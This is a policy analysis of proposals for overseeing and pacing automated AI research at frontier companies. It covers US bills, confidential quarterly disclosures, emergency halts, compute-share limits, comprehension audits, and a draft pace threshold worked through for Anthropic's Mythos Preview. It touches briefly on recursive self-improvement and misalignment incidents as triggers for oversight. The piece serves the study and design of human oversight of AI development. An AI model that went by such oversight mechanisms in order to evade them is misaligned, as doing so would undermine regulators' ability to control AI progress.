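The strongest intervention in the United States this year used no published threshold. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". The government has shown that it can keep a model from customers, but companies can't prepare to meet unpublished criteria.

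Three major proposals were before members of Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
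- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable if their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a pace threshold needs, because evaluators inside a company could see its records and unreleased models. Requiring approval before release does little about a model that is never released. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if the pace has already doubled.

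ARI's August 2026 proposal deals most directly with automated research. It would apply to companies that train models with at least 10^26 calculations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. They would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, much as listed companies file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If something important changed between reports, the company would have four business days to tell the government.

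The filings would rely on figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each type of research. Companies could also estimate how many hours of researchers' work AI had done, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's output a person examined, and whether its volume and speed still allowed a proper review.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 research results a week and people examine 200. Three months later the agents produce 5,000 a week and people still examine 200. The share examined has fallen from 20% to 4%, although the company has not changed its review policy or dismissed any reviewers. A quarterly filing would show this drop, but not whether AI had made the company's models improve faster. For that, the government would still need a capability index and a way to tell how much of any speedup was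 due to AI.

ARI leaves the definition of a "material change" largely to later rules. A workable definition might be a rise of ten percentage points in the share of research computing that agents use, or any new permission for agents to start large training runs. Without a definition this specific, companies would file late or file constantly to be safe.

ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, but not a truthful disclosure alone, so companies would have one less reason to understate their figures. Most filings would stay secret, with public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish industry totals once a year. It would know more than anyone does today, but the public would still have to trust the government to act.

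The proposal would also let senior officials order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That standard is hard to meet for a speed-up, because the harm may be a year away and depend on what the next models can do. ARI therefore also wants each company's framework to state when development must stop, and wants work to stay halted while anyone with authority disputes whether the safeguards are adequate. If that rule had applied to Astra, a regulator who doubted its safeguards could have kept it off the market past 3 September.

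### Small fines and large gains

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the least that the law covers, and a few minutes of revenue for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide sales, which is about eleven days of sales for a company of any size.

Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue, a month-long halt would cost it $500 million, and there is an even chance that a regulator would catch it ignoring the halt. The expected fine for one violation in California is $500,000, a thousandth of what the company would save by ignoring the halt. In Europe the expected fine is at most $300 million, still less than the saving. The European fine would deter the company only if the chance of getting caught were above 83%.

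Other consequences can be more serious. A company caught lying may lose customers, staff and the trust of officials who can block its next release. If it is selling shares, investors can sue over false statements. These pressures are irregular, and they deter lying much more than they deter a company from openly deciding to carry on.

Blocking a company's next model is a stronger penalty than a fine because the company loses more when the model is worth more. Anthropic's June proposal, which explicitly covers automated research, includes both penalties that rise with global revenue and a ban on further releases until the developer corrects a violation. It also offers several options for limiting the agency's discretion. Under one option, the agency could act only if the company had failed to complete a required step, if the outside evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time or access, or if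 the risk assessment or evaluation had found a significant danger. The agency's own view of the risk would not be enough. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would make the choice of evaluator extremely important.

A release ban also has a weakness when applied to automated research, because a company can keep using its best model for in-house research while the ban lasts. It may even put the computing power it would have sold to customers into more research. A rule for this threshold therefore has to restrict the internal use of models or the computing power that goes to research agents.

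### Policies that get weaker once they bind

Holding companies to their own policies gives them a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a doubling. Companies can also rewrite a promise before it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

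Requiring a justification has some value because critics can attack the company's reasoning, but California has no power to reject a bad justification. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. It probably will, but companies can still abandon them openly.

ARI proposes a government minimum that can only rise. The regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle and could change the technical details, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. This would prevent a race to weaken policies. It could also make companies reluctant to demonstrate strong safeguards, because the regulator might then require them of every company, including the one that demonstrated them. A minimum that can never fall is also risky when nobody yet knows how to measure what it covers. If the regulator chose the wrong index in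 2027, it would need a way to replace it without years of argument about whether the new one was weaker.

### Who would do the checking

California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, can receive a summary of a company's internal risks. To check the summary, it would need people who can read experiment logs and rerun a capability index. Companies pay such people far more than most governments can.

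ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. One group would test models, and another would continuously examine companies' practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Tests can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while an on-site examiner can discover that the company never ran the tests.

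Private verifiers could take over some of the work later. Their fees would pass through a government fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. ARI expects government to run short of examiners before it runs short of expertise. That expectation may be optimistic for automated research, where even METR and Anthropic have interpreted much of the same evidence differently.

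There are only a handful of companies to examine, so a government with twenty good examiners could assign four to each of five companies. A government that can't hire that many could still require companies to preserve their records and let an approved outside group read them.

### Rivals abroad

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promises mainly because a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace. National law can largely solve this problem among companies in one country by requiring them all to stop under the same condition, but it can't do this for their foreign rivals.

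The EU can regulate foreign companies that want to sell there, and OpenAI deals with it through an Irish subsidiary. The EU has much less power over a developer that sells nothing in Europe or keeps its research model in its home country. In its policy, Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. Otherwise, if one country required a halt at twice the old pace and another only at five times, companies in the second country could keep accelerating past the pace at which the first required a halt.

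Governments would also have to check each other's companies, which would require the evidence those companies guard most closely. Few governments would let a foreign inspector read the experiment records of their best laboratory. Spending on chips and electricity is easier to observe from abroad, but it shows how much computing power a company has, not how much of its research is done by AI.

The objection about rivals is much stronger against halts than against disclosure. Quarterly filings, preserved records and a resident examiner would take some of a leading company's staff time but hardly reduce its lead, so one country could require them without waiting for other countries.

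## Proposed replacements, and a draft threshold tested on a real case

Most proposals for replacing the companies' thresholds measure something simpler than how much of a speed-up AI caused, which is the hardest question to answer. They measure, for example, what a model can do, where a company's computing power goes, or whether researchers can explain their own work.

| Proposal | What it measures | Who could check it | How it could fail |
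|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at a two-month time horizon | Length of task a model can finish | An outside tester | Nobody has tasks that long |
| AI matters more than half the staff | Output lost by giving up AI | An auditor, from estimates | Estimates differ too much |
| Fast, cheap self-improvement to catastrophic capability | What agents could achieve in about a year | Nobody directly | A real test would be dangerous |
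| Government if-then thresholds | Left to a federal agency | The agency | The agency is slow or short of staff |
| Capability checkpoints | Level of capability | Evaluators inside the company | The industry chooses the scale |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Computing spent on customers and safety | Auditors, from job records | Companies disguise research as customer use |
| Nine-month delay | Age of the models that do AI research | Auditors, from usage logs | Disputes over what counts as research |
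| Monthly risk limit | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Appointed assessors | Assessors guess, or yield to pressure |
| Comprehension audits | Whether staff can explain their work | Auditors inside the company | Staff may understand research that is still too fast |

### Lines on a capability scale

Critics of OpenAI's Critical level want to replace it with a commitment to halt once METR finds a 50% time horizon of two months. They chose two months because a good researcher without AI takes about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepts. They concede that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but they care more that OpenAI commits to one in advance. An independent body would measure the time horizon.

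Two months is about 350 working hours. In April 2026 METR could measure horizons up to roughly 16 hours, about four and a half doublings short of that. At three and a half months per doubling, models would reach a two-month horizon around August 2027.

Somebody would have to build the test before then. If it needs 30 two-month tasks and three people attempt each one, establishing how long the tasks take would require 15 person-years of skilled work. A tester could extrapolate from shorter tasks instead, but a company facing a halt would dispute the extrapolation.

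Clymer and colleagues' first threshold, which compares giving up AI agents with laying off half of a company's engineers and researchers, needs no new tests. If AI multiplies research output by u, giving it up cuts that output by a fraction 1 − 1/u, while laying off half the staff cuts it by about half. The company therefore crosses the threshold when u exceeds 2. The fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey would put the company well past the threshold, but Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 would put it below.

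AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a stricter version in *How to pace the US frontier*. It recommends aggressive slowing once companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Team members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

Clymer and colleagues also define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. AI agents cross it if they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. The agents can have human help, but no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This threshold describes the danger better than most of the alternatives, but the only direct way to test it is to let the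 agents attempt to reach those capabilities.

Governments could also set the thresholds. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development, meaning controlling how fast it advances. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found the term vague and proposed defining it through if-then thresholds. If a company's automated research exceeded a threshold, policy would push its staff and computing power towards serving customers, making AI safer or preparing society for it. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

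IFP would leave the thresholds to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and wants it to have at least $84 million a year. It gives some examples, though not as actual proposals:

- a set gain in capability over a period of time
- an efficient attack on a major encryption system
- a biological weapon that costs less than a set amount to make
- misalignment incidents that cause a set amount of harm

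Only the example about capability gains measures pace, and CAISI would still have to choose the index, the baseline and the number. Incidents that have already caused harm are a very late warning. The main advantage of IFP's approach is that companies would advise on the thresholds without having the final say.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, and proposed capability checkpoints. Bodkin and colleagues group these checkpoints with limits on computing power and object that neither requires evidence that people understand what they are building.

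*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the scale or read it, but not an objection to checkpoints that somebody else controls. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably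 requires an agreement with China.

### Limits on computing power and research models

AI Futures Project would rather control what goes into AI research. In one of its proposals, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving its models. The required shares could start lower, and raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause.

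The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. A regulator can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, and much research is both. Publication makes the distinction less important, because a company that used this computing power to strengthen its models would pay the whole cost and give rivals the results.

Auditors could check the shares against job records, though a company might disguise research as customer use. For example, a friendly customer could use the company's models to generate training data and then sell it to the company. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

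A fixed share also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, 5% of it will equal the company's entire current stock in about two and a half years. A related problem, according to AI Futures Project, is that a fixed share provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and the models can help more with safety.

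A delay on research models would avoid some of this. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's staff could not have used Mythos Preview for research before late November 2026. The delay also has a larger effect when progress is faster. At double the old pace, a nine-month-old model is as far behind the frontier as an 18-month-old model used to be.

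An auditor could apply the rule without estimating how much AI speeds anything up, but would still have to decide which uses count as AI research and whether a small amount of further training restarts the nine months. Settling both points with examples before the first dispute would be sensible.

AI Futures Project would most like a direct limit on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. The project's example limit is roughly 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the total risk would be about 40% (1 − 0.99^51). This is extraordinarily high, but in the same example the risk at full speed is 75%.

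A risk limit would let a company move quickly when it had good safeguards, and would reward it for choosing safer methods. But nobody can measure a 1% monthly chance of an event that has never happened. AI Futures Project accepts that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked.

### Stopping work that nobody can explain

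Comprehension audits test whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. The auditors work inside the company for months and follow its experiments, code changes and upcoming releases. They then choose one piece of work, such as a new training method, which may have involved hundreds of agents. They study its records before telling the team what they have chosen, and call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram.

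The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results showed. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important point. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers don't know.

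The auditors then grade the work. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for fixing the gaps. A failure pauses the release or internal use of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, the team loses its permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases.

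Bodkin and colleagues found some evidence that people are reviewing code less closely. They examined about 2,100 public code repositories, most of them from AI developers. By mid-2026, reviewers made 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on changes in early 2024, before AI agents were common. The drop is large, though comments are an imperfect measure of attention and public projects may differ from frontier companies.

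If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 random audits for the same chance.

No frontier company has tried these audits yet, and two auditors might grade the same meeting differently. The proposed pilot would require auditors to agree at least 90% of the time. A talented team could understand all of its research even while AI progress tripled in speed, so the audits can supplement a pace threshold but not replace it.

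### A number or a judgement

These proposals differ in how much they settle in advance. A two-month time horizon sets a number, while a risk limit depends almost entirely on the assessors' judgement.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The participants were split on whether red lines, meaning limits that trigger a big response, were a good idea. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that worries people. Another, who worked at a frontier company, thought a fixed line would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting.

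Anthropic's experience supports them, since its models passed its fixed tests but could not replace a researcher. Under version 3, Anthropic relies more on judgement and publishes its reasons. In April, Anthropic argued that the basis for its judgement of Mythos Preview was hard to show because the model does so well on tasks that are "well-defined and verifiable enough to serve as formal evaluations". If models do best at the kind of work that tests can measure, a number based on those tests will overstate how close a model is to replacing people.

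The best reply from supporters of fixed numbers is that judgement can drift too, and outsiders are less likely to notice. If Anthropic's responsible officer gradually came to expect more of a model before calling it a replacement for a researcher, no published figure would change. A former frontier company researcher told Field and colleagues that red lines were "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Vague terms also delay enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

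People who favour judgement can answer that even an obviously bad number does harm. Companies rewrite or reinterpret thresholds that seem silly, as Anthropic did with its weapons threshold, and may then feel freer to do the same with sensible ones. Critics can also challenge a company's reasons once they are published. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had relied on the survey in its report and gave METR more detail about it.

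That argument depends on a reviewer having access and on the reviewer's opinion making a difference. The preference for transparency is also harder to defend in one respect than it was at the time of the interviews, which took place before Anthropic declared its own threshold met. When a company reports that its research has dramatically accelerated, somebody still has to decide what it must do.

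A review is more likely to start on time if a number triggers it, but interpreting the findings is better left to judgement. US merger law uses both. Courts presume that a merger is illegal if it gives one firm a large enough share of the market, and the companies can then try to prove otherwise. A threshold for automated research could likewise use a number to set when a company has to explain itself.

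### A draft threshold

The following draft is an illustration, and no company or government has adopted it.

1. The panel measures the slope ratio on a capability index. It uses the benchmarks that the company deposited before training and the original score files, and counts every model from the day staff first use it.
2. The earlier line ends at the last record-setting model of 2025. The later line starts there and must cover at least three months.
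3. If the ratio exceeds 1.5, the panel presumes that AI made progress at least 1.5 times as fast, unless the company's records show otherwise.
4. The panel is three outsiders with no stake in the company. It rules within 30 days of each new record. If it misses the deadline, the threshold counts as crossed.
5. After a crossing, staff may not use a more capable model until the panel confirms that the safeguards in the appendix work.
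6. A change that makes the threshold harder to cross takes effect after 90 days.

The baseline has a fixed end date because a moving baseline would gradually include the faster period. After two years at double speed, the company would appear to be back to normal. The threshold ratio is 1.5 instead of 2 because exceeding it only requires the company to explain itself, so a false alarm does little harm.

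The rule about missed deadlines responds to a weakness that the Institute for Security and Technology found in a proposed US framework. That framework would let a developer release its model if the government's evaluators did not finish in time, so the check would depend on the evaluators having enough staff. Under the draft, delay works against the company, which gives it a reason to hand over its records quickly. An understaffed panel could still hold up a company that had done nothing wrong.

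The draft threshold, like Anthropic's current wording, misses a company where AI only offsets a growing shortage of good ideas, so such a company would also need comprehension audits.

### The draft applied to Mythos Preview

Suppose Anthropic had adopted the draft before it trained Mythos Preview. Staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, so the panel would have had to rule by 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published the system card.

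The panel would first calculate the ratio. The last record-setting model of 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November, so the later line covers the required three months. With the break at that model, Anthropic's published ratio is 1.86, which is above 1.5, so the presumption applies. It would also apply with the break at either of the other two models that Anthropic tried.

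The ratio could also change with the dates used and the benchmarks chosen. Clause 1 dates each model from its first use by staff, and outsiders know that date for Mythos Preview but not for the earlier models. If staff received every model six weeks before release, the ratio would stay the same. If they received the earlier ones only a few days before release, the gain happened faster and the ratio would be higher. The choice of benchmarks matters because a score about two points lower for Mythos Preview would have lowered the ratio to 1.5. Depositing the benchmark list before training would at least stop the company from choosing benchmarks after seeing the results.

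Anthropic would then have to rebut the presumption. Two of the four reasons it gave in April would not help much. Help from any model counts under the draft, so it makes no difference that earlier models helped to build Mythos Preview. The staff claims that proved overstated on inspection were about work Mythos Preview did after the jump, so they are little evidence of who produced the jump.

The other two reasons are directly relevant. The presumption fails if people made the main advances without significant help from AI, which the panel could check against experiment records. Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on progress could also settle the matter, depending on which figures the panel accepts. The table shows how many times faster AI would have made progress, using the estimates of e (how strongly progress responds to research labour) from the earlier attribution discussion.

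| Assumption | Staff twice as productive with AI | Staff four times as productive with AI |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.19, implied by Anthropic's statements | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| e = 1/3, from the share of spending on pay | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| Redwood Research's formula | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| e = 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

Every figure in the twofold column is below 1.5, so Anthropic would succeed whichever formula the panel used. In the fourfold column, it would succeed only if the panel used Anthropic's own implied value.

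The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, which became available too late to contribute much to its own development, so the panel would need the uplift from earlier models. For Opus 4.6, 16 employees gave estimates ranging from 1.3 to 8 times, which is too wide a range to be conclusive. Anthropic would probably have rebutted the presumption if its account of the human breakthroughs is right, but the published evidence isn't enough to confirm that account.

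To reach a ruling, the panel would need to see:

- the score of every model on every benchmark, the date staff first used each model, and the benchmark list as it stood before training
- experiment records and code histories for the advances behind the jump, including failed attempts
- the survey questions, all the answers about earlier models, and the value of e, with the date on which Anthropic settled on it

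Anthropic could publish most of the scores and the survey without revealing how it trains its models. The experiment records are more sensitive, though Anthropic had already shared some detail with outside reviewers. Letting those reviewers rule against the company would be a bigger change.

If they had, Anthropic's staff could not have started using a more capable model until the panel had confirmed the safeguards. That would probably have delayed Mythos 5, which came out in June. If Anthropic had won, the public would have had an outside ruling in March, more than seven months before METR's assessment.

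A panel that accepted METR's November estimates would probably find the threshold crossed instead. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 / 1.18).

If the trigger in clause 3 had been 2 instead of 1.5, the ratio of 1.86 would have been too low to create a presumption, and in March Anthropic would not have had to explain the jump to anyone. An increase of less than one point in Mythos Preview's score would have raised the ratio to 2, and a different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could easily have produced that increase.
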